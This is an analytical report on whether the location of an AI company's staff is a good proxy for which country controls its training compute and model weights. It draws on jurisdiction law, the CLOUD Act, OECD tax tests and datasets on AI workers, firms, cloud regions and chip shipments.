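# Using workforce location as a proxy for control over AI training compute and model weights

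## What does it mean to control training compute and model weights?

Workforce location is the country where a company's staff work. For companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), outsiders can find it fairly easily because people list their employer and city on public profiles, job advertisements name an office, and research papers give their authors' affiliations. It is much harder to learn where a company trains its models, or who can copy or delete the trained models. Cloud contracts are usually confidential, and companies rarely publish where they keep their models. An analyst who wants to know which country controls an AI system may therefore use workforce location as a proxy, meaning observable evidence of something outsiders cannot see. How good that evidence is depends on what "control" means and what is being controlled.

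*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives some idea of how little companies publish. It scores 13 developers on 100 points of disclosure, 34 of which concern how the model was made, such as its data, compute and cost. Of those 34 points, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each score three or fewer, and Mistral and Midjourney score zero. The only one on which a clear majority does well is naming the company that provides their compute, which nine of the 13 do. But a large cloud company runs data centres in many countries, so its name alone does not identify which one a developer used. The index includes a question about the location of the people who produce training data by hand, but none about the location of the chips. Its closest question on weights is whether a developer discloses its measures against theft. Headquarters are easier to find, and a table in the index lists them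 for all 13 companies.

### A place and a file

Training compute means the chips a developer uses to train a model and the computing work done on them. During training, which often takes weeks, the chips process a very large amount of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers. The final numbers are the model weights. RAND, a US research organisation, defined them in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

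Training compute is tied to a physical location because it needs a building, a power supply, cooling and thousands of chips, which are hard to move across a border quickly. Relatively few countries have it. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips, spread over 33 countries, and only 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training. Compute is also useful only while it runs. Shutting it off prevents further training but does not undo the training already done, and a developer that has saved its progress can resume on other machines.

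Model weights, unlike training compute, can be copied. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Copying it takes about three and a half hours over a steady connection of one gigabit per second, or about 21 minutes at ten gigabits per second. The original stays where it was, so nothing visibly goes missing. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that someone who obtains a leading model's weight file can run and adapt it without doing any further research.

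A developer has the least control over model weights once it has published them. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that others may download, modify and deploy Kimi K3. When Willison wrote, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The licence requires a business that sells access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue passes $20 million in a year. Moonshot can sue over a breach of that clause, but it cannot switch off anyone else's copy, and having its staff in Beijing does not change that.

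Most of the difficult cases concern weights that a company keeps to itself, and even these may exist in several places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that earlier RAND work distinguished five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over a network, and installation on a customer's own premises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes confining a model's weights to the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, but only with extremely strong security that another party can verify. Security robust against the most capable states could take many years to build. Until a company demonstrates security of this kind, an outsider has no good reason to assume that the weights are where the model was trained or that only one copy exists.

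Staff location tracks a third asset, know-how, rather well. Training methods and design tricks are held in code and documents, but also in researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this scattered knowledge with weights, which a company can centralise on secured servers. A country where many of a laboratory's researchers work has a good deal of the laboratory's know-how within its borders, but the staff count does not establish that it also has the compute or the weights.

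### Four kinds of control

Control here means the practical ability to decide how compute or weights are used, or to stop their use. Several people can have some control at once. To distinguish the kinds of control, suppose a company employs its researchers in Toronto, has a parent company in Singapore, and rents chips in a Norwegian data centre from an American cloud provider.

Whoever can reach the machines has physical custody of them. Technicians at the Norwegian site can cut the power, and Norwegian police can seize the servers. Physical custody is nearly decisive for control over compute, since training stops when the power is cut. It gives weaker control over weights, because the disks may be encrypted with keys held in Toronto, and a second copy may be stored in a third country.

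Operational control belongs to whoever holds the credentials, meaning the passwords and cryptographic keys that the machines accept. An engineer in Toronto can halt a training run in a Norwegian data centre and send the weights to a different one. The cloud provider also has credentials and can suspend the company's account. Even within a single office, control over compute can be separate from control over weights. A researcher may have permission to start training jobs but not to export the resulting weights. A headcount doesn't distinguish that researcher from the few colleagues who can export the weights, or from the sales team.

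Corporate control is the power to instruct or dismiss staff. The directors in Singapore can tell the Toronto engineers to abandon a training run and can replace those who refuse. The directors may not know any of the passwords themselves, so they rely on staff to carry out their instructions. Staff normally do, but dismissing an engineer does not recover a copy of the weights that the engineer has already taken home.

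Legal compulsion is a state's power to order any of these people to act. A Canadian court could order the Toronto engineers to preserve the weights or hand over a key, and punish them if they refused. Norway could give orders to the data-centre technicians, Singapore to the directors, and the United States to the cloud provider, so four governments could each compel someone involved in the same training run.

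Of these, operational control is the most directly related to staff location, but only if the people with the credentials work where most of their colleagues do.

### Why several states can claim the same system

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over a place, person, company or activity. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2026) sets out the two principles of international law that matter most for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct that takes place in its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may claim jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Norway's claim over the invented company's servers and Canada's over its engineers are territorial. The American claim over the cloud provider's Norwegian operations is based on nationality.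 If one of the Toronto engineers holds a French passport, France has some basis for a claim as well, and none of these claims cancels the others.

Criminal law works in much the same way. *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) says that it is usually territorial, but that a number of American criminal statutes apply abroad, generally where Congress intended them to. In *United States v. Ivanov* (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2001), a man charged with computer fraud and extortion argued that American law did not cover him because he had been in Russia at the time of the alleged offences. The judge refused to dismiss the case.

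Richardson and colleagues argue that whether a legal claim gives a government actual control over a data centre depends on the government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the states concerned. An older edition of *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* notes that investigators working in another country need the host authorities' acquiescence or consent, and preferably their help. American agents cannot enter a Norwegian data centre on the authority of an American statute alone. They can put pressure on people, offices and bank accounts within their reach, in the hope of influencing what happens at the data centre.

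Richardson and colleagues assembled public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. They combined this with an estimate that 54% of the world's compute capacity is in the United States, and concluded that the US government could have legal authority over roughly 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The figure is rough because it uses investment value as a proxy for computing capacity, the data include planned projects, and 36% of the value had no identifiable operator. Limited information on Chinese data centres may also make the estimate too high. Even an accurate figure would show only how much compute falls under US legal authority, not that the United States controls that compute, let alone the model weights it produces.

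### The CLOUD Act test

The US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, shows that a legal claim to data need not depend on where the data are stored. Microsoft and the US government had been litigating whether the government could compel the company to produce communications it stored abroad. Congress settled the question by passing the Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule. The Act added Section 2713 to *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, which requires providers of communication and remote computing services to preserve, back up or disclose customer data "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

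The Act does not define those words. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues*, looked at how courts had read the same phrase in other areas of law and sorted the results by how much legal control and how much day-to-day control a company has over the material. Courts will probably order a company with full control of either kind to produce the material, and are unlikely to order a company with neither to do so. In between, courts weigh the facts, and they tend to demand more from a party to the case than from an outsider, because a party has a motive to withhold damaging evidence.

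In their view, the Act mostly confirmed what American courts were already doing. Their main example is a narcotics investigation from the 1980s, in which investigators served a subpoena on the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with more than 1,200 branches and offices, for records held at its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law forbade it to produce them, and the trial court held it in contempt. The appeal court weighed the competing national interests and agreed that the government could demand the foreign records through the local branch.

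The court needed only one office within its jurisdiction, and the bank's Miami branch was enough. Counting the bank's employees would not have identified Miami, or even the United States, as the place with power over files in the Cayman Islands. An AI company with nine-tenths of its staff in one country and a small office in another may likewise be exposed to legal demands from both governments. Courts outside the United States have made similar demands. Hemmings and colleagues describe two cases in which Belgian courts required Yahoo! and Skype to produce evidence from outside Belgium.

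It is less clear how much of this applies to AI, because section 2713 does not mention model weights. A court would have to decide whether a weight file in rented storage falls within its terms. If it does, the American provider in the invented example might have to disclose a file on its Norwegian servers, although the file could be useless to the recipient if the customer had encrypted it with its own keys. Officials would also need the right legal process. For instance, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires a warrant for the contents of communications that have been in electronic storage for 180 days or less. Section 2713 requires the provider only to preserve, back up and disclose, so at most the government could use it to obtain a copy of the weights. The section gives the government no control over the compute, including no power to halt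 a training run, and no power to have every copy of a model deleted.

### Four indicators to compare

Outsiders can seldom observe custody, credentials or board instructions directly, so they rely on facts about countries, including these four. Workforce location is the country where the staff work, measured by total headcount unless an analyst specifies a narrower group. Headquarters is the country where the company, or its ultimate parent, has its head office; US chip export rules use this measure. Data-centre location is the country where the machines are. The cloud provider's home country is where the company that runs the rented machines has its headquarters.

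For the invented company the answers are Canada, Singapore, Norway and the United States, in that order. Real cases are often simpler, but the indicators can still point to different countries. In data collected by Richardson and colleagues, domestic companies were the confirmed operators of only 11% of data centres outside the United States by value, and foreign companies of about 53%, with the rest unknown. A data centre's location therefore differs from its operator's nationality much of the time. Some policymakers already treat the two separately. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers, with standards for European ownership and for local infrastructure that vary with the sensitivity of the work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also observes that a state may seek sovereignty over some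 layers of AI technology while still depending on foreign providers for others.

When a company's staff, parent, data centres and cloud provider are all in one country, an analyst can use whichever indicator is easiest to collect, usually the staff count. The staff count's value as a proxy depends on how well it indicates control when the four are not all in the same country.

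## What must be true for staff location to indicate control?

Using staff location as a proxy means inferring that a country controls a company's compute and weights because most of the company's staff work there. That inference depends on five assumptions, which are easier to test on a company whose details are all known. Suppose a company has 600 staff, with 420 in country P, 150 in Q and 30 in R. Twelve of them have access to the weights, nine in Q and three in P. The parent company is in Q. The company trains its models in country S, on a cluster of chips it rents from a cloud provider based in T.

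### Five assumptions

The count has to include the people who hold the credentials and make the decisions. It does here, but only 12 of the 600 employees can open the weight file, so 98% of the count is irrelevant to who has access. An employee in Q is about eight times as likely to have access as an employee in P (9 of 150 against 3 of 420). Good security makes the headcount even less informative. In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND advised companies to reduce the number of people authorised to access them. A company that follows this advice keeps the same headcount while fewer people have access, and a group of five can easily work in an office with few other staff.

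Some of the people with access may not be employees. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft. A count of OpenAI's staff at that time would have missed anyone at Microsoft who could reach a copy. Headcount is probably a slightly better proxy for control over compute, because many researchers need permission to start training jobs, but the few people who manage the cloud account and its contract may work somewhere else.

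Those people must also answer to managers in the same country. Even if all twelve worked in P, the parent in Q could order them to hand over their credentials, or give the work to another office and dismiss them. This assumption is fairly safe when senior managers work alongside the engineers, but much less safe for a research office that a foreign parent set up to hire local talent.

The country must also be able to compel the staff. P has legal authority over the 420 people who work there. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes this kind of authority from the operational ability to run AI systems. To turn its authority into control over the weights, P needs a law that covers the order it wants to give and a person within reach who can carry it out. It also has to act before colleagues abroad revoke that person's access, which might take a few minutes.

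The company's own access rules affect what a government can compel. The fourth of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five security levels for sensitive research insights requires two people or a team to authorise access. Suppose the invented company applied such a rule to exporting its weights and required one approver in P and one in Q. Either government could then block an export by forbidding its approver to take part, but neither could compel an export alone.

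Using staff location as a proxy for control also assumes that no other state or supplier can cut off the compute or take the weights. This is plainly false for the invented company. S can close the data centre, T can order the provider to suspend the account, and the provider can suspend it over an unpaid bill. T may also be able to demand data from the provider, as the United States can under the CLOUD Act. Richardson and colleagues count China among the other states whose laws require companies to comply with government requests for data wherever they store it. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data location can make a country's control look greater than it is, because ownership, supply chains and the physical deployment of compute matter too. Staff location is even less closely tied to the machines than data location is,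 so the warning applies to it at least as strongly.

When this assumption fails, P may keep some control but shares it with others. For instance, if a foreign government takes a copy of the weights, P may still decide how the company uses its own copy but can no longer prevent the weights from being used elsewhere.

Finally, the location data have to be accurate and current. Suppose all nine people with access in Q moved to P. P's share of the people with access would rise from 25% to 100%, but its share of total staff would rise only from 70% to 71.5%. Few analysts would notice the change in total staff, and those who did would probably attribute it to ordinary hiring.

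Remote work makes it debatable where some people work. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that drafts model tax rules, addressed part of this problem in an update to its model tax treaty, which its Council approved in November 2025 (Forvis Mazars, *The 2025 Update to the OECD Model Tax Convention*). The guidance on when an employee's home abroad may count as a fixed place of business introduces a threshold of 50% of working time and requires a commercial reason (International Tax Review, *2025 updates to the OECD Model Tax Convention*). Someone counting staff needs a similar rule, but it would be a poor guide to who can take model weights, since an engineer with a valid credential can copy a file during a one-day visit.

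If each of the five assumptions had a 90% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 59% (0.9⁵). They aren't independent, because a company with everything in one country satisfies most of them together, and a company with a foreign parent and rented foreign chips fails several together. The figure only illustrates how a conclusion can be doubtful even when each assumption behind it is likely to be true. Fewer assumptions are needed to show that P has some influence over the weights. It is enough that one person with access works there and that P can compel that person.

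### Which country each indicator names

For the invented company, five indicators name four different countries.

| Indicator | Country | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | P | 420 of 600 staff (70%) |
| People with access to the weights | Q | 9 of 12 people (75%) |
| Headquarters of the parent | Q | Parent company is in Q |
| Data-centre location | S | Rented cluster is in S |
| Cloud provider's home country | T | Provider is based in T |

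Whether it is wrong to infer from headcount that P has control depends on what the analyst wants to know. Obtaining the weights takes only one person who can export them. If one of the three people in P has that permission, P may be able to compel that person to supply a copy. Keeping the weights from everyone else is far harder, because P would have to reach all twelve people and every stored copy. Q is better placed to do this because nine of the twelve work there and the parent can order the company to revoke the other three's access. Even Q can't rule out that one of the three has already made a copy.

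The parent company in Q can decide what the company does with the compute cluster, while S and T can each stop the cluster from running. P could forbid the 420 staff there to work, which might set the company's research back badly, but this would not necessarily stop a training run that engineers in Q can manage without them.

### Base rates

Headcount may still identify the controlling country most of the time, but how often it does depends heavily on which companies are in the sample. Suppose a sample has 100 companies, 70 controlled from country A and 30 from country B. Of these, 63 of the 70 and 12 of the 30 have most of their staff in A.

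| | Controlled from A | Controlled from B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most staff in A | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Most staff in B | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

When most of a company's staff are in A, an analyst who concludes that A controls the company is right 84% of the time (63/75). Over the whole sample, following the staff majority gives the right answer for 81 of the 100 companies (63 + 18). An analyst who had no staff data and always guessed A would be right for 70. The staff data therefore add 11 correct answers per hundred companies, which is useful but less impressive than 84% sounds.

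The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate, which is the share of companies controlled from each country. Most staff are in A at 90% of the companies controlled from A (63/70) and at 40% of those controlled from B (12/30), so the ratio is 0.90/0.40, or 2.25. Before looking at staff, the odds that a company is controlled from A are 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 2.25 gives 5.25 to 1, so the staff evidence raises the probability from 70% to 84%.

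A majority in B is stronger evidence. It occurs in 60% of the companies controlled from B and 10% of those controlled from A, a ratio of 6, but an analyst who relies on it is right in only 18 of 25 cases (72%). One would expect this pattern if A had many AI researchers and foreign companies opened large offices there to hire them.

Even with the same 90% and 40%, how often a staff majority in A correctly indicates control from A depends on the mix of companies. If only 30 of the 100 were controlled from A, it would be right 49% of the time (27/55). If 90 were, it would be right 95% of the time (81/85). But in that second sample, an analyst who followed the staff majority would be right about 87 companies, slightly fewer than the 90 they would get right by always guessing A.

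Including easy cases in the sample can also make the proxy look more accurate than it is in hard ones. Suppose that 50 of the 63 companies in the first table's top-left cell have their staff, parent, data centres and provider all in A. An analyst doesn't need a proxy to choose between countries for those companies. An analyst would want help with the other 25 companies that have a staff majority in A, but A controls only 13 of them, or 52%, so the proxy is right only about half the time.

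To estimate these rates for real companies, researchers would need a group of companies whose controllers are already known, but confidential contracts make such a group hard to assemble. They would also need separate tables for compute and weights, since a company can belong in one column for compute and another for weights.

### How tax law uses the location of people

Tax authorities face a similar problem, and they treat the location of people as evidence. A multinational can assign a valuable patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country that has hardly any staff, and report the profits there. Under the OECD's (2022) guidelines on transfer pricing (the prices that companies in the same group charge each other), legal ownership of an intangible, such as a patent or know-how, does not by itself entitle the owner to keep the profits from it. Tax authorities are supposed to establish which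 companies in the group perform and control its development, enhancement, maintenance, protection and exploitation, and which bear the associated risks.

Under the guidelines, a company controls a risk only if it is capable of deciding whether to take on the risk and how to respond to it, and actually makes those decisions. It can hire others to do the daily work of reducing the risk if it sets their objectives, assesses their results and can end the contract. In one OECD example, Company A hires Company B to carry out part of a research project. A chooses B, decides what type of research B should do, sets the budget and reviews progress at agreed milestones. B runs the research from day to day. The OECD concludes that A controls the development risk, even if the contract assigns that risk to B. This would still be true if B employed ten times as many researchers as A.

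Under this test, headquarters staff do not necessarily have control. Signing documents, formally approving decisions made elsewhere and setting general policy for the group do not count as control. The most important functions for an intangible asset include designing and controlling research programmes, setting priorities for open-ended research, managing budgets and deciding how to protect the result. Owning equipment does not establish control either. In another example, one company owns an asset, a second company in the group decided to invest in it and specified its features, and a third decides how to use it. The owner controls neither the risk of the investment nor the risk that too few customers use the asset. If the asset were a chip cluster, the owner's location would be weak evidence of who decided what ran on it.

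Under the place-of-effective-management test, the country that may tax a company as a resident is the one where the company as a whole is run. *Interpretation Note 6* (2023), from the South African Revenue Service (SARS), locates effective management where people in substance make the key management and commercial decisions for the whole business. It quotes a British tax ruling that this place is "where the shots are called". SARS usually treats the location of the head office, where senior managers and their direct support staff are mainly based, as a major factor, but this need not be where most employees work. It gives little weight to the location of operational managers or of support functions such as accounting and data management. A company's broader economic ties to a country, which presumably include its workforce, are generally irrelevant but may carry some weight when the other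 factors are inconclusive.

In an example from SARS, a subsidiary's managers may approve contracts worth up to 10 million rand, while the parent decides on anything larger. Since 90% of the contracts exceed the limit, the parent appears to have taken over the subsidiary's effective management. In *Unit Construction v Bullock*, a British case that SARS cites, the subsidiaries' constitutions required their own boards to manage them, but the parent's board took all the important decisions. The House of Lords held that the place of actual management mattered, even though the parent had arguably acted unlawfully.

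For the invented AI company, these tests would probably point to Q if managers there chose the research projects and set the budget. They could point to P if the parent in Q only issued general policies and managers in P made those decisions. Neither the 420 staff in P nor the parent's address would be enough to decide between P and Q.

Tax experts have always found it hard to locate a company's effective management. SARS cites OECD guidance that when senior managers in several countries make decisions by videoconference, it may be impossible to identify a single place. *2008 OECD Model* (Avery Jones, 2009) found that the phrase's meaning had been uncertain from the beginning and suggested that it was perhaps time to abandon it. The OECD records that Brazil does not accept its interpretation, and that another country thinks the place of an entity's main and substantial activity should count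 as well, which is somewhat closer to a test based on workforce location. Until 2017, effective management was the model treaty's tie-breaker for a company resident in two countries. The two tax authorities now try to agree case by case, with effective management as one factor among several.

### How far the comparison holds for weights

The search for decision-makers carries over well to AI. An analyst can ask who approved a training run, who may authorise a release and who decides how the company protects the weights. The OECD has a rule that resembles the definition of control used here. If no law or contract identifies an intangible's legal owner, the OECD considers the owner to be the group member that controls decisions about exploiting it and "has the practical capacity to restrict others from using" it.

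With weights, though, people whom tax law largely ignores may have the practical capacity to exercise control. An administrator in a data-management office may be able to copy or delete the weight file without asking anyone senior. A tax inspector can reasonably disregard the administrator, who has no say in where the company makes its strategic decisions, but someone assessing control over weights cannot. Formal approval also matters more for weights than for tax. If the storage system requires a second person's authorisation to release a file, that person has a veto, even if they give little thought to using it.

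The emphasis on development also fits poorly, because running a finished model does not require the people who trained it. Similarly, under the OECD's own guidance, when a company buys a fully developed intangible from outside its group, the buyer's key functions are selecting it, analysing its benefits and deciding to buy. None of these needs many staff. The developers' location is therefore better evidence of who can build the next model than of who controls the current one.

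Tax authorities can also divide profits between countries, so that each country can tax the part earned there. Under the OECD guidelines, a company that funds, controls and performs research should generally expect a higher return than one that only funds it. Model weights can't be divided this way, because a government that obtains one copy has the whole model, even if only 1% of the staff and none of the decision-makers are in its territory.

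Tax authorities also have much better evidence. In South Africa, a company must prove where its effective management is and keep records to support its position. The tax authority, SARS, can look at what directors knew before a meeting, whether they had time to consider it and who prepared their papers. An outside analyst studying an AI company has no such powers and usually has to start with what the company and its employees have made public.

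## What do the data show about where staff, companies and compute are?

Public datasets on AI variously cover people, companies, published models or chips, and each type has its own rule for assigning items to countries. None of the datasets discussed here records where companies keep their model weights or who can access them. At best, they help show whether staff location indicates control over compute.

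### How a dataset assigns a country

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* charts how many large models each country has produced. The data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, and cover models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A model's country is where its authors' primary organisation is located. If the authors belong to institutions in several countries, the model can count for each country, so the national totals may add up to more than the number of models.

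The rule assigns models to countries by institution rather than by individual author. The published definition does not cover organisations with several offices, so an institution's location could mean its headquarters or the office where the authors work. A model built by an American company's London team might count for the United States, the United Kingdom or both. The chart also does not show where the chips are. Epoch's researchers may have missed proprietary and secretive models, whose control is usually the hardest to establish.

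In a Bank for International Settlements working paper, *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) count companies instead. They took candidates from PitchBook, a commercial database, used a language model to separate firms that produce AI from firms that only use it, and checked the results by hand. They found 1,246 firms valued above $500 million. Nearly 700 are based in the United States and around 250 in China, while India and Canada have 22 each. The list includes chip makers, cloud companies and software firms as well as model developers. They assign each company to one economy, even if it has offices in others.

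Counting by company headquarters instead of by place of production can reverse a comparison between two countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which ones each country holds through companies headquartered there or production on its territory. By headquarters, Switzerland has nine elements and Vietnam has one. By territory, Switzerland has one and Vietnam has four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control.

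### Counting laboratories and counting people

A CSET study tried to find out where Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft did their AI research. It predates Facebook's change of name to Meta in 2021 and is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows how much the answer depends on what one counts. The researchers listed the companies' AI laboratories and the kind of work each did, and separately collected figures on where the companies' AI staff were. They could not list laboratories for Amazon, which had placed its researchers in product teams, or for Apple, which did not release information about its research.

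For the other four companies they found 62 laboratories, 68% of them outside the United States. Europe had 19%, mainly in the United Kingdom and France; Israel and China had 10% each; and India had 8%. By coincidence, 68% of the six companies' AI staff worked inside the United States. An analyst who counted laboratories would therefore have concluded that these companies did most of their AI work abroad, whereas a count of staff would have pointed to the United States.

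The two counts differ because the count of laboratories gives one with 20 people the same weight as one with 1,000. If both percentages covered the same companies, and all the AI staff worked in laboratories, the average American laboratory would have about four and a half times as many staff as the average foreign one (68/32 × 68/32). But the staff figure also included Amazon and Apple, and many AI staff presumably worked in product teams, so the true ratio could be quite different.

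For these six companies, the staff count matched headquarters location better than the laboratory count did. All six were American, and nearly half of their AI staff worked around San Francisco and Seattle, where five of the six had their headquarters. But the 68% of AI staff in the United States is a combined figure, so one company could have had 95% of its AI staff there and another 40%. The companies also had 30 locations with at least 500 AI staff each, spread over 15 countries, and each country's government had legal authority over the employees there.

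CSET concluded that the companies set up foreign laboratories mainly to hire talented people, and that American immigration restrictions encouraged this. A laboratory in Paris is therefore fairly good evidence that researchers wanted to live there or could not get an American visa, but much weaker evidence that the company trained its models in France or that anyone in Paris could decide what happened to the models.

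### Newer workforce data

The closest recent equivalent, *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) by the European think tank Interface, counts workers by country rather than by employer. It uses a September 2025 snapshot from Revelio Labs, which collects public professional profiles and job advertisements. Interface identified about 1.6 million AI workers among the 616 million people in the snapshot and used a language model to sort those workers into three tiers. Tier 2 consists of researchers and engineers who work with deep learning, the technique behind today's large models. Tier 1 consists of software developers and data scientists who do not. Tier 0 is everyone else, including non-technical staff at AI companies and people in other fields who have shown an interest in AI.

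The United States has the largest AI workforce overall and the most people in tier 2, which includes the people who train large models. India has a slightly smaller total but more people in tiers 0 and 1. Germany, in fifth place, has nearly 25,000 people in tier 0, more than 75,000 in tier 1 and over 17,000 in tier 2. Only about 15% of Germany's AI workers are therefore in tier 2, and most of them probably work on something smaller than large models.

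Interface also puts India's share of the global AI workforce at "over 16%". The figure first appears in a passage about where AI workers went to university, so it may refer to people who studied in India rather than people who work there. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with Interface's count of more than 207,000 AI professionals in Bengaluru, who alone would make up about 13% of the 1.6 million. The 16% is best treated as a rough indication that India's share is large.

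Many of these people work for foreign companies. Bengaluru has more than 880 global capability centres, offices that multinationals set up to do work for the rest of the group. Rishabh and Shreeti report that only 22 large AI firms are based in India, so a good part of the country's AI workforce probably answers to managers abroad.

### Where the chips go

The newest national figures on compute come from trade records. In an October 2026 estimate summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz put 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Their method relies on almost all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Packaging is a late stage of manufacturing, so Taiwan's exports are a good guide to where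 finished chips go next.

China received about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China had roughly half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives Epoch's figures as 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

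The 72% is well above the 54% that Richardson and colleagues used for the American share of world compute capacity. Using 72% in their calculation would raise the share of compute potentially under US legal authority from about 76% to 85% (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.48). The two estimates may not count the same hardware, so the difference mainly shows how much such totals depend on the choice of data.

Customs records are evidence that shipments crossed a border, but smugglers try to avoid or falsify them. Two trading countries can also report different amounts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz takes the gap as a sign of possible smuggling on that scale in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

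Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. If the 10% figure left out all of these chips, which it may not, China's true share would be about 15%. The United States would still have several times as much compute as China.

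Counts of known data centres are also incomplete. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch's data on large clusters of AI chips and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

Trade records don't show who owns or uses the chips after they arrive. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is close to the 72% of compute that went to the United States, but the two figures don't cover the same set of chips. The 71% includes any chips that Microsoft owns in Ireland and excludes any that a smaller company owns in Texas.

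Ownership does not establish use either. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate project that estimates how much compute leading developers use for research, training and running their models. These estimates are more useful for analysing control, but a total in H100-equivalents does not identify the country where a particular model was trained. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large systems are available remotely, so their location does not necessarily determine who uses them. For example, Chinese companies use chips abroad, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts this use at roughly a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026.

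### Where developers can rent chips

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped public-cloud compute as of October 2023. They checked the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to see which cloud regions let customers rent any of five models of Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common type of AI chip. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the five chips.

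China had 27 of the 101 regions and the United States had 22, but the United States had more regions with the most powerful chips. The H100 was available in eight American regions, one Dutch region and none in China. The older A100 was available in 18 American regions and nine Chinese ones. American export controls are an obvious reason for China's shortage, but they do not explain why most other countries also had mainly older chips. One possibility is that new chips reach American data centres first.

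Counting regions has the same drawback as counting laboratories, because a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with tens of thousands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies. None would or could say how many chips a region had, but they generally agreed that American regions were likely to have more chips of any given type. The census also excludes private clusters and Google's own AI chips, so it would miss the hardware used to train some important models. It is better evidence of where a developer without its own data centre could have rented chips in 2023 than of where any particular developer rented them.

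### Comparing the national shares

The table below compares the figures. The 1.6% figure for India's share of compute comes from a Hindi explainer on the news site ABP Live about AI's need for chips and electricity. The explainer doesn't name a source for the figure. The percentages for firms and cloud regions are each country's count divided by the total.

| What is counted | Date | United States | China | India | Source |
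|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| AI workers identified from public profiles | September 2025 | Largest; share not given | Not covered | Over 16%, possibly by place of study | Interface |
| AI staff of six American companies | Before late 2021 | 68% | Not given | Not given | CSET |
| AI firms worth over $500 million | 2025 | About 56% | About 20% | 2% | Rishabh and Shreeti |
| Public-cloud regions with Nvidia AI chips | October 2023 | 22% | 27% | 3% | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
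| Public-cloud regions with the H100 | October 2023 | 89% | 0% | 0% | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
| AI compute received | 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | About 10% | 1.6% (basis not stated) | Epoch AI; ABP Live for India |

The US shares of staff (68%) and compute (72%) are close but not comparable, because the staff figure covers six American companies several years ago and the compute figure covers all AI chips in the world. India's workforce share seems to be about ten times its compute share. The gap is probably partly because software developers need far less compute than people who train large models, and partly because people in India use chips in other countries. National totals do not show how much each factor contributes.

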